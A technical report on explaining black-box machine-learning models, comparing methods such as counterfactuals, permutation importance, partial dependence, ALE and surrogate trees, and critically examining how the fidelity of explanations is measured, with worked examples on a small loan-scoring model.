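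| Squared differences, rescaled | GPA 3.5, LSAT 33.1 | GPA 2.9, LSAT 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, rescaled | GPA 3.7, LSAT 32.4 | GPA 2.7, LSAT 34.9 |

The first row contains impossible grades because GPA has a much smaller range than LSAT, so even a large change in GPA adds little to the distance. The search also gave race, a yes/no feature in this dataset, values such as 0.3 and −0.4. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once for each permitted value and keeping the nearer result. The counterfactuals for the black students then changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The white students' counterfactuals left race unchanged, but this does not show that race was irrelevant to their scores, because a counterfactual identifies one set of changes that works, not every feature that affects the prediction.

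A counterfactual that is valid for the model can still be useless to the person. Nobody can change their race, and a higher income may require a new job, which could alter other features. The method of Wachter and colleagues ignores such links because it treats features as independent. They reply that accurate causal models are difficult to build, and that independence is a sensible assumption when someone is checking their records for mistakes. This is a good defence when the aim is to find a wrong entry in a credit file, but it is weaker when someone is planning how to qualify for credit next year.

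A decision may also have several good counterfactuals. The approved applicant would lose the loan if she lost either her income or her clean history, and the two changes are equally small. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people a varied set, which the explainer can collect by starting the search from different random points.

### Permutation importance: how much accuracy depends on a feature

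The remaining methods are global. Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which are large collections of decision trees. An analyst measures the model's average error, or loss, on data with known outcomes, shuffles one feature's values among the rows, and measures the loss again. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, express the result as a ratio they call model reliance:

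reliance = loss with the feature shuffled / loss with the original data

A value of 1 means shuffling makes no difference, and a value of 2 means it doubles the loss. Suppose each score in the loan model is the applicant's true chance of repaying, and the loss is the squared gap between the score and the outcome (1 for repaid, 0 for not). The original loss is 0.195. Shuffling income raises it to 0.280, a ratio of 1.44, and shuffling history raises it to 0.220, a ratio of 1.13. The separate increases add up to 0.110, but shuffling both features independently of the outcome adds only 0.105, because both separate increases include the interaction between income and history.

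Unlike the other methods in this section, permutation importance needs the true outcomes as well as the model's outputs. It measures a feature's effect on the model's loss, which is narrower than its influence on the score. If a lender's model used a feature unrelated to repayment and to every other feature, shuffling it would leave the loss unchanged on average, so the ratio would be 1 even if the feature changed every applicant's score.

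Fisher and colleagues also stress that the number applies to only one model. Another model may be just as accurate but rely on different features, so they compute the lowest and highest reliance among all models of a given type that predict nearly as well as a reference model. They applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending, by fitting stand-in models to its published scores. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors. This assumes that at least one good stand-in relies on those features as much as COMPAS does.

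### Partial dependence: the average output at each value

Importance does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the score. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced partial dependence plots for this purpose. The explainer sets one feature to the same value *v* in every row of the data, leaves the rest of each row alone, and averages the model's outputs:

PD(*v*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *f*(*v*, *rᵢ*),

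where *rᵢ* is the rest of row *i*. Repeating this for a range of values gives a curve. In the loan model, with the four combinations equally likely, each curve has two points.

| Feature | Set to "no" | Set to "yes" | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | (0.2 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.25 | (0.5 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Clean history | (0.2 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.35 | (0.3 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.55 | 0.20 |

These rises equal the slopes of the equally weighted linear fit, so adding them up misses each score by the same 0.05, which is as close as any sum of one-feature effects can get to this table. The curves do not show the interaction, and a second model with exactly the same curves makes this clear:

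| High income | Clean history | Loan model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| No | Yes | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The second model approves the applicant with a high income and a poor history, because her score reaches 0.6. In the loan model the two features reinforce each other, but in the second model each matters less when the other is present. Someone with only the two curves could not tell which model they came from.

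Effects can even cancel completely. Molnar's chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* describes a feature that raises the prediction for half the data and lowers it for the other half, which produces a flat curve. One remedy is to draw a separate line for each row, called an individual conditional expectation curve. In the loan model, the lines for history rise by 0.3 for people with a high income and by 0.1 for the others. These lines show that effects differ but not which feature causes the difference, so regional plots split the data by that feature.

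Another remedy is to plot two features together. Friedman did this for a model that estimated titanium levels in 13,317 garnets. Gallium had very little effect when zirconium was at its lowest, and vice versa, but the effect of each grew as the other increased. He notes that a partial dependence curve fully describes a feature's effect only when that effect is added to, or multiplied by, the effect of the other features.

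### Accumulated local effects: small changes to real cases

Setting a feature to the same value in every row can create off-data inputs, which are combinations of values that hardly ever occur. In Molnar's example, a model uses height and weight. Finding its average output at a height of two metres means assigning that height to everyone, including people who weigh under 50 kg. Permutation has the same weakness, and *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns that permutation results can be highly misleading when features depend on one another.

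Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid these combinations. The calculation for height would go as follows:

1. Divide the range of heights into intervals with about the same number of people in each.
2. For each person in an interval, query the model twice, once with the height at the top of the interval and once with it at the bottom. Keep the person's other features as they are.
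3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the shortest interval to the tallest, and shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

Each query changes a real person's height only slightly, so the inputs stay close to the data. Simply averaging the model's outputs for people who really are about two metres tall would mix the effect of weight into the height curve, because those people are also heavier. ALE avoids this by keeping each person's weight the same in both queries, so any separate effect of weight cancels out.

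Apley tested this on 200 simulated points with two nearly equal features, where the true output was *x*₁ + *x*₂². He fitted a regression tree with 100 leaves. At low values of *x*₁ the partial dependence curve was far too high, because it averaged in the tree's poor predictions for points with low *x*₁ and high *x*₂, where there were no data. The ALE curve stayed close to the true straight line. With a grid of 50 values, partial dependence also needs 25 times as many queries as ALE for one feature and 625 times as many for a pair.

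ALE curves for single features still hide interactions. A yes/no feature has only one interval, so in the loan model ALE gives the same rises as partial dependence, 0.4 and 0.2. Apley's example is a model that multiplies two features, *x*₁ × *x*₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The partial dependence curve for *x*₁ is flat at zero. If the features follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the ALE curve is ρ(*x*₁² − 1), which is U-shaped when ρ is positive and flat when ρ is 0. Apley finds it unclear which curve is more meaningful and advises against reading either without the plot for both features together. Permutation importance would show that *x*₁ matters if the outcomes follow the product, so high importance alongside a flat curve suggests an interaction. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) builds an importance measure on ALE because existing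 measures often disagree drastically when features are highly correlated.

### Surrogate trees: a small model of the whole

A global surrogate can represent interactions because each path through a decision tree combines several conditions. For example, a tree with two tests can represent the rule that approves only applicants with both features. TREPAN, the 1996 program, also allows tests of the form "at least two of these three conditions", which kept its trees small. Its trees for protein-coding DNA had 10 tests on average, compared with 155 for the standard C4.5 program, although each test was harder to read.

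TREPAN draws each feature of its new examples separately. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) instead fit a mixture of clusters to the training data and sample new examples from that mixture, which preserves some of the relationships between features. Like TREPAN, their program generates extra examples for each branch before splitting it. Its trees matched the black box better than those of CART, a standard decision-tree program, on all twelve problems they compared, though often by small margins.

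They also checked whether repeated runs give the same tree. For a forest that predicted diabetes risk, two trees from separate runs had the same test at 52% of corresponding positions with 2,000 samples per choice, and at 67% with 20,000. With an older method, the figures were 22% and 25%. Even with the better method and 20,000 samples, about a third of the tests depended on which samples the program drew, so any single branch may reflect the sampling rather than the forest.

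Larger trees can match the model more closely but are harder to read. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) measures this trade-off using tree depth and number of leaves. Average fidelity can also hide poor fidelity for particular groups. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) tested short trees and additive models as surrogates and found that fidelity for some subgroups differed from the average by up to 13.5%. Gaps remained even when the black box was trained on equal numbers of people from each group.

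### The methods compared

| Method | Question it answers | What it returns | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which features matter around this input? | Weights of a linear fit | Interactions, and how far the weights apply |
| SHAP | How does each feature contribute to the gap between this output and the background average? | Amounts that add up to the gap | How much of each amount comes from interactions |
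| Anchors | Which conditions are enough for this prediction? | A rule with its precision and coverage | Cases outside the rule, and what would change the prediction |
| Counterfactuals | What is the smallest change that gives a different outcome? | One or more altered inputs | The role of features that stay the same |
| Permutation importance | How much does accuracy depend on this feature? | One number per feature | The direction and shape of the effect |
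| Partial dependence | What is the average output if everyone has this value? | A curve | Interactions and differences between individuals |
| Accumulated local effects | How does the output respond to small changes in realistic cases? | A curve centred on zero | Interactions, unless plotted for pairs |
| Surrogate tree | Which small tree behaves most like the model? | A tree of tests | Cases where the tree and the model disagree |

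## How is fidelity measured?

Measures of fidelity do not all test the same thing. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that this is because readers can interpret the same explanation as different claims. For example, an explanation of a loan score that lists income first could mean that the score would fall without a high income, that a high income is enough to keep the score up, or that the listed numbers predict how far the score would move. An evaluator has to first choose which of these claims to test.

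The common measures of fidelity test one of four things: whether a surrogate gives the same outputs as the model, whether removing the important features changes the output, whether the attributions predict the size of that change, or whether someone who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs.

### Agreement between the surrogate and the model

When the explanation is itself a small model, an evaluator can run it and the black box on the same inputs and compare the outputs. The equally weighted linear fit to the loan model, for example, misses each of the four scores by 0.05. There are three usual ways to score this:

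- The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error. Here it is also 0.05.
- R-squared compares the squared errors with how much the black box's scores vary around their mean. Here it is 1 − 0.01/0.21 = 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit.
- The share of matching decisions is 100%, because both models put only the applicant with both features above the cut-off of 0.6.

The share of matching decisions depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.52, the line would approve the applicant with a high income and a poor history (it gives her 0.55), but the black box would still refuse her (it gives her 0.5), so the share would drop to 75%. R-squared depends on how varied the inputs are. The same errors of 0.05 would give an R-squared of zero in a group whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.05.

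The evaluator also has to choose the neighbourhood, meaning which inputs count and by how much. Suppose a LIME kernel divides a case's weight by ten for each feature that differs from the approved applicant's. The refitted line has an R-squared of 0.99 under those weights. If all four applicants count equally, the same line's R-squared falls to 0.87, because it predicts 0.03 instead of 0.2 for the applicant with neither feature. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) lists this dependence on the data among the fundamental properties of faithfulness measures. A surrogate's fidelity score therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the neighbourhood.

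### Removing features

A list of important features gives no outputs to compare with the model's, so evaluators often remove the features and measure how the model's output changes. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two such tests for images, along with an explainer of the same name. The deletion test removes pixels in order of importance and plots the probability of the predicted class. If the ranking is good, the probability drops quickly and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area.

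For the approved loan applicant, let removing a feature mean changing it to "no":

| Order | Scores during deletion | Area | Scores during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.50 |
| History first | 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.40 |

Both tests give a better score to the explanation that ranks income first. They use only the ranking of the features, so attributions of 0.4 and 0.2 get the same score as attributions of 0.59 and 0.01.

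The result depends on the replacement value. If the evaluator resets features to the values of an applicant with a high income and a poor history, removing income changes nothing. The deletion area is then 0.725 with income first and 0.575 with history first, so the explanation that ranks history first now scores better. For images, Petsiuk and colleagues note that every replacement can introduce false evidence. For example, an oval patch on a plain background may look like a balloon to the classifier. They used a blurred background for insertion, which gave all methods higher scores. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in small blurred patches from their surroundings.

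In lending, the purpose of the explanation can narrow the choice of reference profile. US lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure, developed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated it with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval boundary, because the notice should show applicants where they fell short of qualifying. With a much stronger reference, the notice could list a feature first even though the applicant's value for it was already good enough.

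Evaluators must also decide how much to remove. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), most studies go through all the pixels, but some stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) points out that the first few steps largely determine the score anyway. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) adds that sharply focused maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion. Both papers prefer deletion because it keeps the test images closer to the original. This argument is reasonable, but the preference also favors the papers' own methods. The method proposed in *Making Sense of Dependence* leads on deletion, and RISE beat the one proposed in *Look at the Variance!* on insertion in all four comparisons.

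Other measures remove a fixed set of features in one step. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score when the evaluator removes the most important features, so a large drop is good. Sufficiency is the drop when the evaluator keeps only those features, so a small drop is good. Two related measures, PGI and PGU, add random noise to the most important features and to the remaining ones, respectively. Their results depend on the amount of noise. For example, a decision tree's output stays constant between its thresholds, so with very little noise almost any ranking would score zero on both.

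### Removing features and retraining

A model may do badly on an altered image because the image lacks important information or because it looks unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the two with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the explainer.
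2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of them with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each setting.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A steeper drop means a better ranking.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the original network was 76.68% accurate. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the images looking unfamiliar to the network, not from lost information. With retraining, three common gradient-based explainers ranked pixels no better than chance, although they had seemed to work without it. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than chance.

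A serious drawback of ROAR as a measure of fidelity is that it tests new models instead of the one being explained. Suppose a lender's data contains both annual and monthly income, and the black box uses only annual income. An explanation that names annual income is correct. But if the evaluator removes that column and retrains, the new model can use monthly income without losing accuracy, so the correct explanation appears to fail. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant features and test several levels of removal to address it. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR is more a measure of how well an explainer finds the dataset's key features than of its fidelity to the model. Retraining also requires the training data, so an auditor with only query access can't use ROAR.

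The form of the explanation also affects ROAR scores. In a test on small images in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing alone raised one method's score to the level of the two best methods. Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the most important pixels and removing the rest, but this variant barely distinguished between the explainers.

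### Matching attributions to changes in the output

Removal tests ignore the size of the attributions. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use the numbers themselves. Their measure, which others call faithfulness correlation, is

corr over *S* of [ Σ φ*ᵢ* for *i* in *S*, *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *S* at baseline) ],

where φ*ᵢ* is the attribution of feature *i*. The evaluator draws random sets *S* of a fixed size, resets their features to baseline values, and checks whether the sets with larger total attributions produce larger drops.

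Whoever computes the score chooses the size of the feature sets, how many to draw, and the baseline. A model with thirty features has 142,506 sets of five, and Bhatt and colleagues warn that a sample may give an inaccurate estimate. For the baseline, they mention an input with an output near zero, the average of the training data, or values from a generative model. Correlation ignores scale, so attributions a hundred times too large get the same score. In the loan model, the only useful sets contain one feature each, and any explanation that gives income a larger attribution than history gets a perfect score of 1.

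Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a squared error, which does penalize the wrong scale. Infidelity is

INFD = E[ ( *I*·φ − [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*)] )² ],

where *I* is a random perturbation that the evaluator subtracts from the input. The product *I*·φ is the drop that the attributions predict, and the square bracket is the actual drop. Lower values are better. For the approved applicant, the evaluator could change one feature at a time to "no", which lowers the score by 0.5 or 0.3, or change both at once, which lowers it by 0.6:

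| Attributions (income, history) | Infidelity, one feature at a time | Infidelity, both at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.4, 0.2 (SHAP, compared with neither feature) | 0.01 | 0 |

Each list is perfect for one kind of perturbation and imperfect for the other, though neither is wrong about the model. Yeh and colleagues proved more generally that the gradient is the best explanation for tiny changes to single features, and that Shapley values are best when sets of features are weighted as in SHAP. The choice of perturbation can therefore decide which explainer scores best. When they tested explanations of handwritten digits by removing random squares from the image, KernelSHAP had an infidelity of 1.20, compared with 0.46 for an explanation they had optimized for removing squares, a difference they say is to be expected.

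Infidelity has no fixed scale either. For plain gradient explanations (multiplied by the input), it was 2.38 on the digits, 15.99 on small colour photographs and 0.25 on ImageNet. The models' outputs and the perturbations also differ across these datasets, so the low ImageNet figure does not show that gradients explain ImageNet models best.

Shanklin and colleagues proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four features and an output of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity uses these single removals, while the other two measures use the top two features of each list:

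| Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different list ranks first under each measure. The top list gives the exact effect of removing each feature individually, but its two leading features produce an output of only 1 on their own. This is because features interact, so one that matters a great deal when the others are present can have very little effect without them.

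### Predicting the model from the explanation

Simulatability tests measure how often people, or a program that stands in for them, correctly predict the model's output after seeing explanations. The experimenter has to choose the test cases, the number of explanations, and how to treat unanswered questions. In the anchors experiment with 26 students, the last choice affects which method scores higher on the income data. Students who had seen one anchor made no mistakes but left more than half of the questions blank, while students who had seen one LIME explanation answered most of them. Counting blanks as wrong gives about 43% correct for anchors and 61% for LIME, but counting each blank as a coin toss gives about 72% and 66%.

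When a program makes the predictions, the experimenter also has to decide which cases the program may apply the explanation to. The simulated users in the same paper applied LIME explanations to every case but applied anchors only where the anchors' conditions held, which penalizes LIME for not stating any conditions.

Yeh and colleagues ran a related test with 16 people. They trained two classifiers on pictures of birds and frogs with captions, one that relied on the picture and one that relied on the caption. Participants saw an explanation and had to say which half of the image, picture or caption, the model used. They were right 88% of the time with the explanation that minimized infidelity, and between 47% and 53% of the time with the three others, which is no better than guessing. This suggests that low infidelity can help people, but each percentage comes from only 32 answers. The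 best explanation also had an advantage, because they had optimized it for removing the left or right half of the image, the same distinction that participants had to make.

### Plausibility, stability and simplicity

Plausibility, or how well an explanation agrees with what people expect, is different from fidelity. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that recognizes a car partly from the road beneath it. Their paper also uses the pointing game, which counts an explanation as correct if its most important pixel lies inside a box that people drew around the object. An explanation that correctly pointed to the road would fail this test. The survey respondents who assumed their explanations were right because the explanations fitted expectations were also checking plausibility.

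*Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) shows how easily the two mix. It explains the positive rating that a financial language model gives to a sentence about strong quarterly earnings. Shapley values assign 0.95 to "strong", 0.05 to "earnings" and −0.02 to "for this quarter", which Chen and Guo say matches intuition. They also formally require that a word's attribution not be negative if the word never lowers the model's score in any context compared with the baseline word. That requirement concerns the model, but the appeal to intuition tests the model and the explanation together. If the model had learned to treat "strong" as bad news, a faithful explanation would give the word a negative number, and a financial expert might reject the explanation because of it.

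A stable explanation changes little when the input changes slightly. Yeh and colleagues point out that an explainer that returns the same list for every input is perfectly stable but useless. On ImageNet, the explanation with the lowest infidelity (0.04) was also the least stable of the seven they compared. However, stability and fidelity do not always conflict. On the handwritten digits, averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image made the explanations much more stable and cut infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84.

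An explanation is easy to simplify if it doesn't have to be faithful. Bhatt and colleagues measure complexity as the entropy of the attributions, which is zero if one feature gets all the credit and highest if every feature gets the same amount. A loan explanation that mentions only income has zero complexity, but it leaves out a feature the model uses.

### What an average can hide

Evaluators usually report the average fidelity over many cases. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports average insertion scores on ImageNet of 0.50 for RISE and 0.34 for LIME, with spreads (apparently standard deviations) of 0.26 and 0.25. The gap between the methods is smaller than the variation between images, so RISE's higher average does not guarantee a better explanation of any particular image. Some of that variation may come from the images rather than the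 explanations, since the classifier needs more pixels to recognize some objects than others.

The errors may also be concentrated in one group. The surrogate "approve anyone with a clean history" can match nearly all the loan decisions and still be wrong about every applicant with a clean history and a low income. A lender who wants to explain individual refusals would need to know the fidelity for each group, and ideally each case, as well as the average.

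### What recent papers call fidelity

Two papers from 2026 show how much definitions of fidelity differ. Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*, define fidelity as how well an explanation approximates the black box's predictions. They list four metrics for it, including infidelity and faithfulness correlation, but none of these compares a surrogate's predictions with the model's. Shanklin and colleagues use "faithfulness" for accuracy about the model's behaviour on a particular input, and they count eight formulas as measures of it.

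Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, replace the *k* most important features with their averages and calculate

*F* = 1 − |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without the top *k*)| / |*f*(*x*)|,

leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Applied to the linear explanation of the approved loan applicant, with "no" as the replacement value, this formula gives 0.375 for *k* = 1. The same explanation has an R-squared of 0.95 and a faithfulness correlation of 1.

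The formula also contradicts Ralinirina and colleagues' interpretation of it. They write that a score near 1 means that removing the top features noticeably shifts the prediction, but the formula gives 1 when the prediction does not change at all. In the loan model, an explainer that correctly put income first would get 0.375, one that put history first would get 0.625, and one that chose a feature the model ignores would get a perfect 1. They later describe the scores in a way that matches the formula, saying that they move close to 1 if a model is so confident that removing important features barely changes its output.

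This affects their conclusions. They tested SHAP and LIME on models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar from 83 features. For the neural network, removing LIME's top three features gave a score of 0.984, from which they concluded that these features were important to the network. But according to the formula, the prediction changed by only 1.6% on average. Removing SHAP's top three changed it by 16%.

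For another model, XGBoost, the score stayed at about 0.62 whether Ralinirina and colleagues removed three features or 82. They attribute this to overconfidence, but the top three features may account for nearly all of the change. In that case, both explainers had found the features that matter.

They also average fidelity with stability to get a "Trust Score", which for the neural network is 0.812 for LIME and 0.729 for SHAP. If we subtract their fidelity score from one before averaging, to match their stated interpretation, LIME gets 0.427 and SHAP gets 0.465, which reverses the ranking.

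## Do the fidelity measures themselves work?

A fidelity measure should give better scores to better explanations, but some, such as the formula of Ralinirina and colleagues, don't. Researchers can catch such faults by applying a measure to a model whose true explanation they know and checking the score, or by damaging an explanation by a known amount and checking whether its score gets worse.

### Decision trees with known explanations

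Earlier checks compared metrics with conditions that a good metric should meet, which only helps people who accept those conditions. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, used decision trees instead, because anyone can read how a tree reaches its prediction. They trained one tree on each of two sets of 52,000 synthetic images, the first with black backgrounds and the second with textured ones. Each tree had to predict a number that depends on how many circles, squares and crosses an image contains.

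Their explanation of a prediction lists the pixels that the tree tests to reach it, each weighted by impurity, a measure of how much the training cases at that test still differ. They treated these explanations as perfectly faithful and computed four metrics on 2,000 test images from each set. Two of the metrics appear earlier in this report. The other two are faithfulness estimate, a variant of faithfulness correlation that changes one part of the image at a time, and region perturbation, which resembles the deletion test.

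| Metric | Correct value | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86.3 million |

No metric returned the correct value on average. Infidelity also varied between images, from 0 to 481 in the first set alone. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that current metrics are not reliable enough for real use.

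This conclusion is too strong, because a correct explanation of this kind would not always get the "correct" value. Suppose a tree scores loan applicants by testing income and then history. The explanation weights each feature by the variance of the scores at its test, which is 0.0525 for income and 0.0225 for history. These weights put the right features in the right order. But infidelity compares them with changes in the score, and setting each feature to "no" lowers the approved applicant's score by 0.5 for income and 0.3 for history. The infidelity is therefore about 0.14, not 0. Region perturbation has a similar problem, since its highest possible value depends on how far the model's output can fall.

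The difference between the two backgrounds is better evidence. The same procedure produced both sets of explanations, yet faithfulness correlation fell from 0.79 on the black background to 0.30 on the textured one. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues blame off-data inputs, because a blacked-out patch blends into a black background but not into a textured one. This is plausible, although the two trees also differ. They also say that all four metrics did worse on the textured images, but region perturbation rose slightly.

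### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a fidelity measure and test it alongside five established ones. They argue that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, one should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from the explanation alone. Their score is the R-squared between the rebuilt predictions and the model's own on held-out data.

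For partial dependence and accumulated local effects (ALE), rebuilding means summing the curves' values for the applicant and adding the average output. In the loan model, income contributes ±0.2 and history ±0.1, which reproduces the equally weighted linear fit and its R-squared of 0.95. Only the overall level is left to fit, so a powerful learning program can't make up for a poor explanation.

SHAP and LIME explain one case at a time, so Selbæk and Hammer first convert their output into curves. They sort the training cases into 20 bins by the value of a feature and average the feature's attributions in each bin. For example, SHAP gives high income 0.225 for the approved applicant and 0.175 for the applicant with a poor history, which average to 0.2, the same as the partial dependence value. Because LIME returns slopes, Selbæk and Hammer first multiply each slope by the distance between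 the case's value and the feature's average.

They warn against the simpler method of predicting a new case by averaging the SHAP totals of nearby cases. SHAP values always add up to the model's output minus the background average, so invented attributions with the same totals would give the same predictions.

The study covers 13 real datasets, 9 synthetic designs and four model families: random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines. The average R-squared on the real datasets was:

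| Explanation | Intact | Curve values shuffled | Intact, with refitted curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

Shuffling keeps the heights of each curve but assigns them to the wrong feature values. After shuffling, all four scores fell below zero, which is worse than always predicting the model's average output. The measure therefore depends on what the explanation contains.

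The last column shows the effect of using a regression to multiply each curve by its best coefficient. LIME gains 0.22, far more than the others, because its ridge regression shrinks the slopes and makes the curves too flat. Its low score comes largely from this error in scale, so 0.540 understates how well the curves show the shape of each effect. Adding up their original values would still give poor predictions.

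Selbæk and Hammer also ran a control with no explainer. They used the same bins to average the model's own predictions at each feature value, then refitted the resulting curves, which scored 0.781. SHAP, ALE and partial dependence scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher, although ALE's margin was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). LIME's refitted score was lower than the control's. So once a regression has rescaled the curves, most of the score comes from how well any sum of one-feature curves can imitate these models, and the choice of explainer adds little.

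### The best additive summary

A function is additive if it is a constant plus a separate function of each feature. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, the additive function closest to the model *f* in mean squared error is

E[*f*] + Σ ( PD*ⱼ*(*xⱼ*) − E[*f*] ),

where PD*ⱼ* is the partial dependence curve of feature *j* and E[*f*] is the average output. This is exactly the function they rebuild from partial dependence.

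The loan model shows why. The rebuilt scores miss the real ones by 0.05, −0.05, −0.05 and 0.05. These errors average to zero among applicants with a high income, and also among those with a low income, a clean history or a poor one. An additive function can only raise or lower the score of everyone who shares a feature value, so no such adjustment would reduce the errors further. The remaining error is pure interaction, which is 5% of the variance in this case. The features must be independent because partial dependence combines each value of a feature with everybody's other features. If they are independent, this gives the same average as using only the people who really have that value.

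A low score can therefore mean that the explanation is poor, or that the model depends so much on interactions that no additive explanation could do well. When the features are independent, the partial dependence score distinguishes these cases, because it is the highest score any additive explanation can reach.

The theorem no longer holds when features are related. In Apley's example of a model that multiplies two features, *x*₁ × *x*₂, both partial dependence curves are flat, so the rebuilt function predicts the same value for everyone. If the features have a correlation of 0.5, the scores work out as follows:

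| Additive summary | R-squared |
|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0 |
| SHAP, averaged into curves | 0.55 |
| ALE | 0.55 |
| Best possible | 0.64 |

SHAP does better than partial dependence here because its attributions come from real cases, in which *x*₁ and *x*₂ tend to be high or low together. Averaging the attributions of cases with a similar *x*₁ reflects this pattern, whereas the averaging in partial dependence removes it.

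The experiments agree with the theory. SHAP scored slightly below partial dependence on all five synthetic designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average. Across the 13 real datasets, it scored 0.096 higher on average and was ahead on 12. Partial dependence and ALE scored too similarly to rank. Selbæk and Hammer had excluded another dataset because partial dependence failed so badly on it for one support vector machine that the result dominated the averages. Including that dataset would probably have increased SHAP's lead.

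They suggest using the gain from refitting as a quick test for dependence, because multiplying the curves by new coefficients cannot help when the features are independent. For the neural network, the gain stayed within 0.3% of zero in the independent designs and reached 59% when every pair of features had a correlation of 0.85. For the random forest, it was only 3.9% at that correlation, so the size of the gain is a poor measure of how strong the dependence is. A gain of zero doesn't prove independence either, because in the multiplication example the partial dependence curves stay flat whatever the coefficients.

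Selbæk and Hammer also used AUC to score the rebuilt functions against the real outcomes. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of four families) | 0.917 |
| Additive model trained on the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
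| Linear model trained on the outcomes | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from ALE | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

These figures are relevant to choosing between a black box and a readable model. But they are weak evidence of fidelity, because the linear model beats two of the four explanations despite having no connection to the black box.

### Six metrics on damaged explanations

For the second kind of test, Selbæk and Hammer added random noise to each explanation's curve, with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 times the curve's own. Separately, they shuffled the curve's values. They then counted how often each metric gave the intact explanation a better score than the damaged one, which would happen half the time by chance.

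| Metric | Noise of 0.5 | Noise of 2 | Shuffled | Average of all four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| Rebuilt predictions | 93.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% | 96.7% |
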